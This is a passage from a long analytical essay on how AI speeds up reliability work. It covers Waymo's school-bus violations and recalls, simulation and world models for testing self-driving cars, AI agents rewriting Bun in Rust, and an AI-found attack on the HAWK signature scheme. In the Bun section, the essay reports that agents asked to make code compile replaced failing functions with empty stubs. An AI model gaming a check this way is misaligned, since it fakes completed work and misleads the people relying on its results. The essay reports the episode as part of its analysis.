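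The district's police also argue that people learn faster than Waymo's cars. About 98% of the drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get another. "The Waymos were not learning," assistant chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). The 98% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if only about one car in 100 gets a ticket, most drivers would avoid a second one that semester even if they learned nothing. The fall in total violations since the cameras arrived is better evidence that tickets work. A robotaxi fleet can in principle learn faster than people because one good update corrects every car, but the whole fleet has the same fault until that update arrives.

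### Who found the failures?

Waymo found at least one of these failures itself. According to the recall report, Waymo's field monitoring identified a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on September 22 and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but it's unclear from the report whether it was the same car. In October, engineers were analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing extended stop arms, so Waymo must have been keeping some count.

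Outsiders found many of the others. Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing before the district checked its cameras. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations, but that means little unless its buses carry cameras like Austin's. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because of its cameras, while those from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car.

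Koopman also says Waymo should have known about the problem before the Atlanta video, and it may have known about some of it. NHTSA asked how Waymo first learned of each incident. The answers would show what share Waymo's monitoring detected before a school district or a reporter did.

AI could speed up this step a lot. The law on passing school buses is unusually clear, so a program could search each day's recordings for any car that passed an extended stop arm. It would miss cases where the car's sensors didn't detect the arm, which are some of the ones engineers most need to find.

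### One repair, several causes

Waymo traced the fault behind the recall to a software release of August 20, 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, when a car was waiting behind or beside a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way and should move.

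This is a convincing explanation for some of the violations, but it can't account for all of them:

- Austin recorded its first in the opening week of classes in August, about a month before the wide deployment.
- Waymo said the Atlanta car in the video had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a news story from December 2025.
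- Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, so it can't have stopped and then changed its mind.
- On January 12 the wrong answer came from a person.

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August fault, while Austin and Atlanta together reported at least 25 violations. Even a perfect repair of that fault might therefore have prevented only about half of the violations, a reliability gain of 0.3 of a nine.

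The August release also broke something that had worked better before, a risk measured by Adams's 15% figure for IBM. Koopman points out that most of Waymo's 100 million miles came from earlier software, and he is right that those miles are weak evidence of how a new version will behave around school buses. But he goes too far in calling the incidents a "collapse" of Waymo's safety argument, since the fleet's injury crash rate stayed far below the human rate throughout.

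Repairing the fault has its own risk, because the feature that misfired is meant to keep robotaxis from getting in the way. On March 1, 2026, for example, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in downtown Austin, and a police officer had to move the car. An engineer who makes the cars more likely to wait behind a school bus has to make sure the change doesn't also make them more likely to block an ambulance. AI can help engineers write such a change faster, but they still have to test it in all the situations it might affect.

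### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, Waymo tried to fill a gap in what its cars had seen by collecting data on school buses. The district supplied a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for the four-hour session. Waymo told The Independent that it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions." Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said there were another two or three violations afterward.

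Some of those may have happened before the session could help, because Waymo had to turn the recordings into new software, test it and send it to the cars. Waymo hasn't said when it did so. Recordings of flashing lights also address only part of the problem. They can help the software recognize a bus that is loading children, but they don't teach it what to do when it classifies the car as blocking that bus, and they don't prevent a remote agent from giving a wrong answer.

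A parking lot also leaves out much of what makes the real situation difficult, such as a bus half hidden at a corner or four other drivers going past while the Waymo waits. Engineers can add variety with generated training scenes, but they must first know which variations matter. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that without some understanding of everything that might happen, "it's hard to know what to design around."

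Waymo could have lowered the risk by keeping its cars away from school buses until it had shown that the repair worked, as it later restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents. Koopman notes that Austin has had a school bus tracking app since 2016 and that districts publish their stops and times, so Waymo might not have needed to shut down for eight hours a day. Waymo defended itself by citing its overall record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. That is a reasonable argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but it doesn't explain why the cars couldn't avoid a few hundred known stops.

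### The slow part was confirmation

| Date | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First event that Waymo linked to the August release | 0 |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out the repair | 38 |
| November 5 | Rollout begins | 44 |
| November 17 | Every car has the repair | 56 |
| December 1 | A Waymo passes another Austin bus | 70 |
| March 25, 2026 | Another violation in Austin, added to the NTSB investigation | 184 |
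| November 6 | NHTSA opens the recall query | 410 |

Diagnosis and coding took at most 38 days. If AI tools had let Waymo finish the rollout a month earlier, it might have avoided about seven of the 12 citations it linked to this fault, assuming they were evenly spread over time. The earlier rollout would not have fixed the other causes, which Waymo still had to discover.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair doesn't show that the repair did nothing. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 26 million miles between the start of Austin's school year and November 17. It drove another 100 million in the first half of 2026. If the incident rate per mile had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents in those two periods would have come in the second. If the rate had fallen by 70%, the second period would still have had slightly more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA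 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps its incident total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the rate changed.

Austin's counts are more informative because the same cameras recorded violations before and after the repair. The district had recorded 19 violations by November 14 and 24 by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, that is about one per school week after the repair, compared with 1.5 before, a drop small enough to be due to chance. From mid-January to late March there seem to have been only one or two more, while the pre-repair rate would have produced about 13. The big improvement seems to have come around January, two months after the repair. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing early in 2026 that the company was developing several fixes and had already added some to its software, and these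 may explain the improvement.

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, a claim St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That period includes about 20 weeks of school in Austin, in which the old rate would have produced 30 citations. If the claim is complete, and Waymo drove as much in Austin as before, the rule of three puts the new rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. That is good evidence for one nine of improvement. To show a second nine in the same way, Waymo would need about 200 school weeks without a citation, or more than five years.

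Waymo could confirm a repair much faster with its own data, because it operates in many cities. If its cars encounter 3,000 school buses a week, one week without a violation would put the failure rate below one in 1,000 encounters, and ten weeks would put it below one in 10,000. This works only if Waymo's monitoring catches every violation, which could be tested by checking how many of the violations recorded by Austin's cameras had already been flagged by Waymo.

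NHTSA is still investigating why the later incidents happened and whether the repair was adequate. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began, between early 2027 and early 2028.

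## Simulated crashes and generated scenes

Waymo had to wait for its cars to meet more stopped school buses before it could find the remaining failures or tell whether a repair had worked. In a simulator, engineers can run thousands of encounters with a stopped bus overnight. If the simulated failures are close enough to the real ones, a company can find failures and confirm repairs by buying more computing power instead of waiting for more encounters on the road.

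### Importance sampling

A simulator that copies ordinary traffic spends most of its time on trials where nothing goes wrong. Suppose a car fails in one trial in a million, and engineers want to measure that rate to within 10%. Chance makes a count of failures vary by about its square root, so they need about 100 failures (100 plus or minus 10), which takes about 100 million trials.

Importance sampling can cut this number drastically. The engineers draw hard situations more often than they really occur, then give each one a weight that corrects for this. If a situation x has true probability P(x), and the sampler draws it with probability q(x), its weight is:

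P(x)/q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed trials divided by the number of trials. Suppose the sampler draws every failing situation 10,000 times as often as it really occurs, so that one trial in 100 fails. Then 10,000 trials produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 trials gives a failure rate of one in a million, still with a precision of about 10%.

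The method underestimates the failure rate if the sampler misses a type of failure. Suppose half the failures happen when another car cuts in and half when something falls off a truck, and the sampler never draws falling objects. If one trial in 100 still fails, 10,000 trials estimate the rate at half a failure per million, to within 10%, and a million trials give the same estimate to within 1%. The true rate is twice as high, but the error bars don't reflect this because they measure only the scatter among the situations the sampler draws.

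Including falling objects at their natural rate hardly helps. In 10,000 trials, there is only a 0.5% chance of seeing even one failure involving a falling object. If one occurs, it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 100 failures per million, which is a hundred times too high. Almost any single estimate would therefore be wrong, even though the average over many repetitions would be right.

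### The curse of rarity

Engineers therefore need to know which situations to sample more often, and driving has far too many situations to list. A neural network could learn which ones to pick, but Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* that rarity makes this hard to learn too.

A network learns by calculating how a small change to its parameters would affect the result on each example, then averaging over many examples. Examples of ordinary driving contain almost no information about crashes but still add random noise to the average. Liu and Feng prove that if a fraction ρ of the examples matter for safety, leaving the others out of the average reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million matters, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The proof assumes that important and unimportant examples are equally noisy,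 which Liu and Feng expect to be true mainly at the start of training.

The network's training data must include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show which actions avoided a crash. It can omit the uneventful minutes before a crash. Deciding which moments to keep is itself a research problem.

Liu and Feng suggest three ways around the curse:

- Train only on the examples that matter.
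- Build AI that can reason about rare events from ordinary ones, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours.
- Make dangerous situations rarer, for example with roadside sensors that detect what a car can't see around a corner.

The first way makes much better use of the dangerous moments a company has already recorded, but it can't supply kinds of danger missing from the recordings.

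### The Michigan experiment

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained the traffic around a self-driving car to test it.

The simulated traffic normally behaves like the human drivers in two large sets of recordings. Every tenth of a second, a formula estimates which nearby vehicle could most easily cause a crash within about a second. A neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The other vehicles keep driving normally. Because the simulator records the probability of each move, the researchers can calculate the weight of each crash.

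To get around the curse of rarity, the researchers trained the network only on moments when a move by the traffic could affect the chance of a crash. In the highway simulations, this removed more than 99% of the time steps. The table shows how many tests they then needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
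| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the first row, about 23,000 simulated miles replace 47 million, a speedup of about 2,000 times. Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent, but the speedup was only about a tenth of that because a few crashes with large weights dominated the estimate.

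The last two rows are less impressive than they look. A real Lincoln sedan drove on the tracks and reacted to virtual traffic. Even with the speedup from simulation, the test would have needed about 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so the researchers switched to a simpler model of traffic. The track results therefore can't be used to estimate how often this car would crash among real drivers. The simulator also sent the car the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so the experiment tested its planning and steering but not whether its cameras and lidar could detect anything.

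In one version of the experiment, the sampler missed failures. The network learned from traffic it was controlling, and the estimated crash rate was too low. A network trained this way can't learn that a dangerous move causes crashes if it never tries that move. Feng and colleagues fixed this by gathering the training data with a constant 1% chance of a dangerous move. They could check the fix against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic, but the same check would take a thousand times as many tests for a car that crashes one-thousandth as often.

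The corrected method matched ordinary simulation on crash types, crash severity and near misses. It also worked on a second driving system without retraining, at about 1,000 times the normal speed. This could let companies that release software often test each version instead of relying on miles that an older one drove. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems.

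These comparisons were all between simulations. They are good evidence that the method estimates the simulator's crash rate correctly, but that rate is only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

### World models

The Michigan simulator tracked the positions and speeds of vehicles. To test a car's perception as well, engineers need the images and lidar readings the car would receive. They can replay recordings, but a recording is of limited use once the car acts differently than it did in the original drive. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic ignores you. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the car, and the scene changes with its actions.

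A world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, can supply such scenes by generating the sensor data. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

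Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change the car's path, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole new scene in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

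Waymo said the model would help its service expand to more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). But The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The announcement therefore showed what the simulator could do but didn't measure how much more reliable the cars had become. The simulator will probably keep improving quickly, since Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* has already succeeded the model it was built on.

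Ten weeks after that announcement, on April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. It recalled 3,791 vehicles but was still developing a final repair when it filed the report on May 6.

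Waymo could generate a flood scene, and its car could detect a flood, but the car still made the wrong decision. The failure occurred on a faster road than a cul-de-sac, which may be why earlier tests hadn't exposed it. In August, Waymo cited a police officer's hand signals as a case where vision-language models improve a car's reasoning. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had failed to stay stopped for such signals and some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

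These recalls show that a company with one of the most advanced driving simulators can still discover serious failures on the road. They aren't evidence that simulation is useless, because the failures it prevented never became public.

### Does training on synthetic events help with real ones?

Engineers can also use generated scenes to train the car. Published experiments measure the benefit better than Waymo's announcement does, but most test only whether software detects an object.

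The largest gain is in detecting an object that was almost absent from the driving data. *M4World* (2026) found fewer than five clips of trucks hauling large trees, whose branches hide nearly the whole vehicle from behind, in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. It adapted a world model to those clips, generated 500 new ones and added them to 50,000 real clips of ordinary driving. The trained detector found 69.7% of tree-hauling trucks, up from 1.0%, and its performance on ordinary objects didn't change.

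The test contained only 99 labeled views of such trucks. Because so few real clips exist, these views probably show only a handful of vehicles, perhaps including some that the world model learned from. The detector still missed 30% of the views, down from 99%, which is a gain of half a nine for one object.

Still, this looks like the sort of help the long tail requires, because with so many fixes to make, each one has to take little work. Adapting the world model took only a few hundred training steps, but someone first had to notice that tree-hauling trucks were a problem.

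Gains are smaller where the software already has some real examples. *SynthDrive* (2025) raised detection precision for rare categories by 3.5% by training on about 60,000 generated folding signs and warning tripods. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a significant improvement in route planning when the real training set was small. Synthetic data may help even when real data are plentiful, since *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports gains from adding it to a large real dataset, especially in difficult conditions.

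Synthetic data can also stand in for real data from a new place. For *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), researchers rebuilt recorded streets in a simulator, generated realistic images of them and used those images to train two detectors, DETR3D and PETR. They then tested the detectors on real images from the same area. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
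| Real images from other areas | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic images only | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real images from other areas plus synthetic images | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Real images from the test area | 48.8 | 55.2 |

The mixture did slightly better than real images from the area itself. This could shorten the work of launching in a new city, but it is weaker evidence about rare events. The researchers made only a preliminary attempt to create those, by editing a recording so that a car overtook and then stopped.

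In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured whether a complete driving model crashed, rather than measuring only detection. They started with real front-camera videos of rare events and generated the views that a car's other cameras would have recorded. They tested the model in a simulator, in situations such as work zones and encounters with unusual vehicles.

| Extra training for the driving model | Share of test scenes with a collision |
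|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 11.1% |
| The same plus rare events, with real side and rear views | 0% |
| The same plus rare events, with generated views | 0% |

The generated views worked about as well as the real ones, but most of the improvement came from the random drives, which weren't selected for rare events. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 18 test scenes, so the last drop, from 11.1% to zero, means two fewer collisions and could easily be chance. Adding a second collection of rare events didn't help, and the collision rate rose to 5.6%, or one scene.

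Other results show that more synthetic data does not always help. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested a type of camera that records changes in brightness. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real data, and performance improved almost linearly as the share of real data in training rose. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes earlier work on lidar in which detectors trained first on synthetic data and then on real data did no better than those trained on real data alone. Both used the older CARLA simulator, in which people build the scenes by hand, so newer generated scenes may do better.

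### A simulator that leaves out the crash

World models learn from recordings, and almost all recordings of driving end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects their predictions. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 dashcam videos of real crashes and stopped each one shortly before the impact. They gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, the last frame and the path of the car carrying the camera, and had them generate what came next.

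Starting from half a second before impact, Vista generated a crash in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%, although all the original videos ended in a crash. In one scene, a van was crossing the car's path. Vista made the van disappear, and GEM stopped the car despite instructions to keep going.

This is the same problem as the sampler that never draws falling objects, but it is harder to notice. Engineers could ask for a dangerous situation, watch it begin realistically and conclude that the car had handled it, when the simulator had removed the danger. Vista and GEM are research models, and the experiment didn't include Waymo's model. Genie 3's much broader training might reduce the bias, but Waymo hasn't published a test like this one.

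The researchers then trained a new model on a mixture of routine driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. The new model generated the crash in 86% of the scenes. This is encouraging for AI-assisted engineering because public crash videos come from miles other people have already driven, so a company doesn't have to wait for its own cars to crash.

The new model also helped choose between actions. In 200 difficult scenes, two driving systems each proposed a path, and only one path succeeded. Choosing with the new model gave an average score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing correctly. The researchers also pulled a pedestrian dummy in front of a real van in six trials. A person drove the van, and the models judged the recorded images afterwards. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose braking every time, while Vista chose it 30% of the time.

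The new model has the opposite weakness to some extent. It generated a crash in 8% of uneventful clips from the crash dataset and in at most 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. With a 1% false alarm rate, a car that checked once a second would wrongly predict a crash about every 100 seconds. That rate may be acceptable for ranking two paths, but it is far too high for estimating how often crashes happen.

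### Wrong details and wrong frequencies

Even when a simulator includes the crash, it may get important details wrong. *SSP* (2026) compares generated video, controlled simulation and physical proving-ground tests of the same dangerous events. It warns that flaws in generated video can change the event, such as how two vehicles move relative to each other. It recommends generated scenes for variety and physical tests to confirm the results. A company can't run many physical tests, but it may need far fewer if it first uses simulation to select the important ones.

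A second problem is that engineers may not know how often a situation occurs. Importance sampling multiplies each failure by a weight that depends on the situation's true probability. In the earlier example, 10,000 trials gave a failure rate of one in a million, to within 10%. If the dangerous situations are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the true rate is ten in a million, and running more trials will not correct the error.

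Engineers can use traffic recordings to measure how often drivers make common moves such as cutting in, but they may have only a rough guess of how often a 40 mph road floods to a certain depth. Generated scenes are still useful without these frequencies, because a failure in one realistic scene is enough to reveal a fault, and engineers can rerun that scene to see whether a repair works there. But they can't use those results to work out how many nines of reliability the car has. At present, simulation can speed up the search for faults more than the proof of a low failure rate.

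### Events that nobody thought of

Finally, engineers can't generate an event they haven't thought of. Suppose they can describe situations that account for 90% of a car's failures, and they eliminate all of those failures in simulation and on the road. They would gain one nine. The remaining failures all come from situations they didn't describe, so simulating the same list faster would gain them nothing more.

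AI may be able to extend the list. In one part of the Michigan study, a network controlled the eight cars closest to the self-driving car and learned to make it crash. In one case, three cars boxed it in. In another, one car cut in to make it brake, which gave a second car room to change lanes and cause a crash 2.8 seconds later. Nobody had scripted either sequence. But the network could only make the cars accelerate, brake and change lanes, so it could find new combinations of familiar moves but couldn't produce other kinds of hazard, such as a flood.

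Language models and video models can generate a wider range of scenes. *One Image is All You Need* (2026) uses an AI agent to write descriptions of rare scenes and an image generator to turn them into pictures. Detectors trained only on these pictures were competitive with detectors trained on real ones. An agent could also read every public crash and recall report and generate variations on each.

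Waymo's recalls suggest that variations on familiar scenes matter more than new categories of scene. Any driving instructor could have listed stopped school buses, flooded roads, closed lanes and police hand signals. The difficulty was in details such as a car waiting beside the bus or a flood on a faster road. A scene with six features and ten options for each has a million versions, and AI can generate and test many more of them than people could.

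A simulation of the car's sensors alone would never have produced the January 12 failure, in which a person gave the wrong answer about a school bus. Someone or something also has to judge whether the car behaved correctly in each of the million versions. That is easy for a closed lane but harder for standing water, where the correct behavior depends on the depth. An AI judge such as Waymo's Critic may also share the driving software's blind spots.

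It is also hard to tell how complete the list is. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that there is still no standard way to measure how much of the long tail a set of generated scenes covers. It also warns that a system can improve on synthetic dangers without becoming safer on real roads. One test would be to give an AI system only the information available at the start of 2026, have it generate likely failures, and count how many of that year's real failures are among them. If it generated 90% of the real failures, in enough detail for engineers to reproduce each one, they would have good reason to expect to gain about one nine of reliability by fixing what it found.

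## Software that a machine can check

In some software work, a computer can check whether a result is correct. A test passes or fails, an attack on a cipher recovers the key or doesn't, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Engineers who simulate a flooded road, by contrast, still have to decide what the car should have done. Because automatic checks replace much of the testing that would otherwise require real use, AI help should speed up reliability more for this kind of software than for cars.

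### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Bun's developers already tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors, but new errors kept appearing. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. Moving to Rust would therefore let the developers catch many of these faults before the program ran.

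In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that AI agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days that May, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. That may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because people keep adding features to the old version. Sumner isn't a neutral source, since he works for Anthropic, the AI company that bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model the agents used.

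Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files. After that, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece, and two others searched it for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning. None of the code worked at the end of this stage.

The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. Next they ran Bun's own tests, about 60,000 in all, which make more than a million individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version. Each failing test gave the agents an error message to start from and a quick way to see whether a fix had worked. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and by May 14 every test passed on all six platforms.

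The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, which stopped the problem within hours. The later tests could also catch this, because an empty function compiles but usually gives the wrong answer. Sumner also checked that the tests were running, and reports that none had been skipped or deleted.

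The new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the old one. Building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one, so a server that rebuilds its code all day is much less likely to run out of memory. These changes improve reliability, but Sumner published no crash rates, so we can't express the improvement in nines.

### Faults that got past the tests

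If Bun's 60,000 tests were a random sample of real use, passing them all would put its failure rate below one in 20,000 with 95% confidence. But engineers chose the tests, and the agents kept changing the code until it passed. The result is good evidence that the code works in the situations tested, but much weaker evidence that it works in others.

By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for mistakes also added a file to a list. The Rust compiler leaves such checks out of the version that users install, so the file never reached the list and live reloading broke for some projects, though developers' own test builds still worked. Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent left in the code. It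 cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 3 | Translation starts | 0 |
| May 14 | All tests pass and the Rust version replaces the old code | 11 |
| June 17 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starts using it | 45 |
| July 8 | Sumner reports 19 regressions, all fixed | 66 |
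| August 20 | Stable release | 109 |
| October 10 | Version 1.4.3 fixes 166 more issues | 160 |

The August date comes from Bun (2026) and the October figure from *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). Claude Code gave the new version wide exposure before the stable release. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy in July and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the change.

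Other users still found new faults. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues and label at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Some hostnames stopped working on Macs connected to a VPN, short network timeouts ended too early, and a popular 3D graphics library broke. Version 1.4.0 contained many other changes, so the translation may not have caused all 14. Still, this resembles what happened to Bishop and Bloomfield's telephone switches. Even millions of copies of Claude Code won't expose a fault in a Bun feature that Claude Code never uses.

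By Sumner's estimate, the agents translated the code about 33 times faster than three engineers would have. The whole job sped up much less, because the translation took only 11 days but another 98 passed between passing the tests and the stable release. If a human rewrite had also needed those 98 days, it would have taken 463 days instead of 109, which makes the AI-assisted job 4.2 times faster. Some of the 98 days went to new features, so the speedup would probably have been larger if the team had released the translation alone.

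A translation is also close to the best case for an automatic check, because the old program defines the right answer. Bun has a second reference because it aims to behave like Node.js, an older JavaScript tool. Bun 1.4 added 1,517 of Node's own tests to the ones that run on every change. A team building something new has neither reference, so it must first decide what the program should do and write the tests.

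After the translation, Bun's developers began running its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) on generated inputs around the clock. By July 8, the parsers had processed 100 billion inputs. A service with 2.5 million requests a day would need almost 110 years to handle as many. The testing led to about 15 proposed repairs, which an AI system wrote and people reviewed. Computing power replaced exposure to real use here, at least for finding crashes, which a computer can recognize without knowing the right answer. The testing could still miss cases where a parser misread a file without crashing.

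### A flaw that two years of review had missed

A security fault can do frequent harm even if ordinary use rarely triggers it. A third of the faults in Adams's IBM data would each affect a typical user only once in 5,000 years, but an attacker who learns of such a fault can trigger it every day. Searching code systematically for faults is therefore worth far more for security than Adams's figures suggest it is for preventing ordinary failures.

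HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the U.S. standards agency. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. The project took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography.

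We can't calculate a speedup by dividing two years by 60 hours, because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK full time and the model built on research that people had published. But the model found a serious flaw that the normal process had missed, before anyone relied on the scheme. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, this reduces the number of faults at the start, which requires no exposure.

Finding the flaw in HAWK didn't produce a working signature scheme. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026), who writes for the security company Entrust, reports that doubling the key size would restore the security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive, and that its designers withdrew it. Wetmore argues that the evaluation worked as intended. That seems right, although the next candidate will have to go through the same process.

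The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. That project cost about the same, but confirming the result was much slower:

| Result | Can people run the whole attack? | Time to find it | Time to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Yes | 60 hours, including confirmation | Included |
| Weakened AES | No | One week | Nearly a month for two researchers |

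The HAWK attack runs on a computer from start to finish, so researchers can see whether it works. The AES attack would require an impossible amount of data, so researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to follow the argument. AI sped up both finding and confirming the HAWK attack because the check was quick and automatic, but most of the work on the AES attack moved to the people who had to confirm it. The Hacker News (2026) likewise describes verification as the visible bottleneck, based on Anthropic's account.

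These two successes were hand-picked, but a broader test suggests they weren't flukes. The Hacker News reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength ones.

An attack can prove that a scheme has a flaw, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the scheme is secure. If Mythos had found nothing in HAWK after 60 hours, the scheme would have looked safer despite still having the flaw. AI attackers can therefore help remove faults quickly without showing how many remain.

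### More faults than people can repair

AI tools are also finding faults in software that millions of people use, including software that other checks depend on. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used such tools to find memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries. In some cases, code that followed all of Rust's safety rules could still cause the kind of error those rules are supposed to prevent.

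Bun's developers moved to Rust for its protection against memory errors, but about 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked "unsafe," so the compiler allows operations there whose safety it can't check. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argues that so much unsafe code suggests the rewrite missed its goal. The concern is reasonable, since a single unsafe line can corrupt memory that other code uses. But the labels, which the old version lacked, help engineers find the code that needs inspection, and 27,000 marked lines are far easier to inspect than all 780,000.

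Finding a fault improves reliability only after someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic says AI models now find so many bugs that the people who sort, confirm and repair them struggle to keep up. Volunteers do much of this work. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, published 34 security flaws in September 2026, its highest monthly total so far. It published them in 16 days, before stopping all security work for almost three weeks to give its volunteers a rest.

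Gascón doesn't say how many of those flaws AI found, so the record doesn't prove that AI caused a surge, but it does show how little spare capacity there is. Suppose AI tools report 100 real faults a month to a project whose volunteers can repair 30. Doubling the search speed would add another 100 faults a month to the backlog without adding any repairs. To become more reliable, the project would need help making and reviewing repairs.

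AI can also write the repairs, but then people have to review far more changes. According to Piirainen, an automated account made 15,800 commits (recorded changes) to Bun in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each automated commit, the reviews would take about 2,600 hours, or a month's full-time work for 16 people. Bun also had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting, compared with 441 for React, a widely used JavaScript library.

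Piirainen is a disappointed user, and his figures measure how much Bun's code is changing, not how often it fails. But with that much change, people are very unlikely to be reading all of it carefully, so Bun's reliability depends heavily on its tests and AI reviewers.

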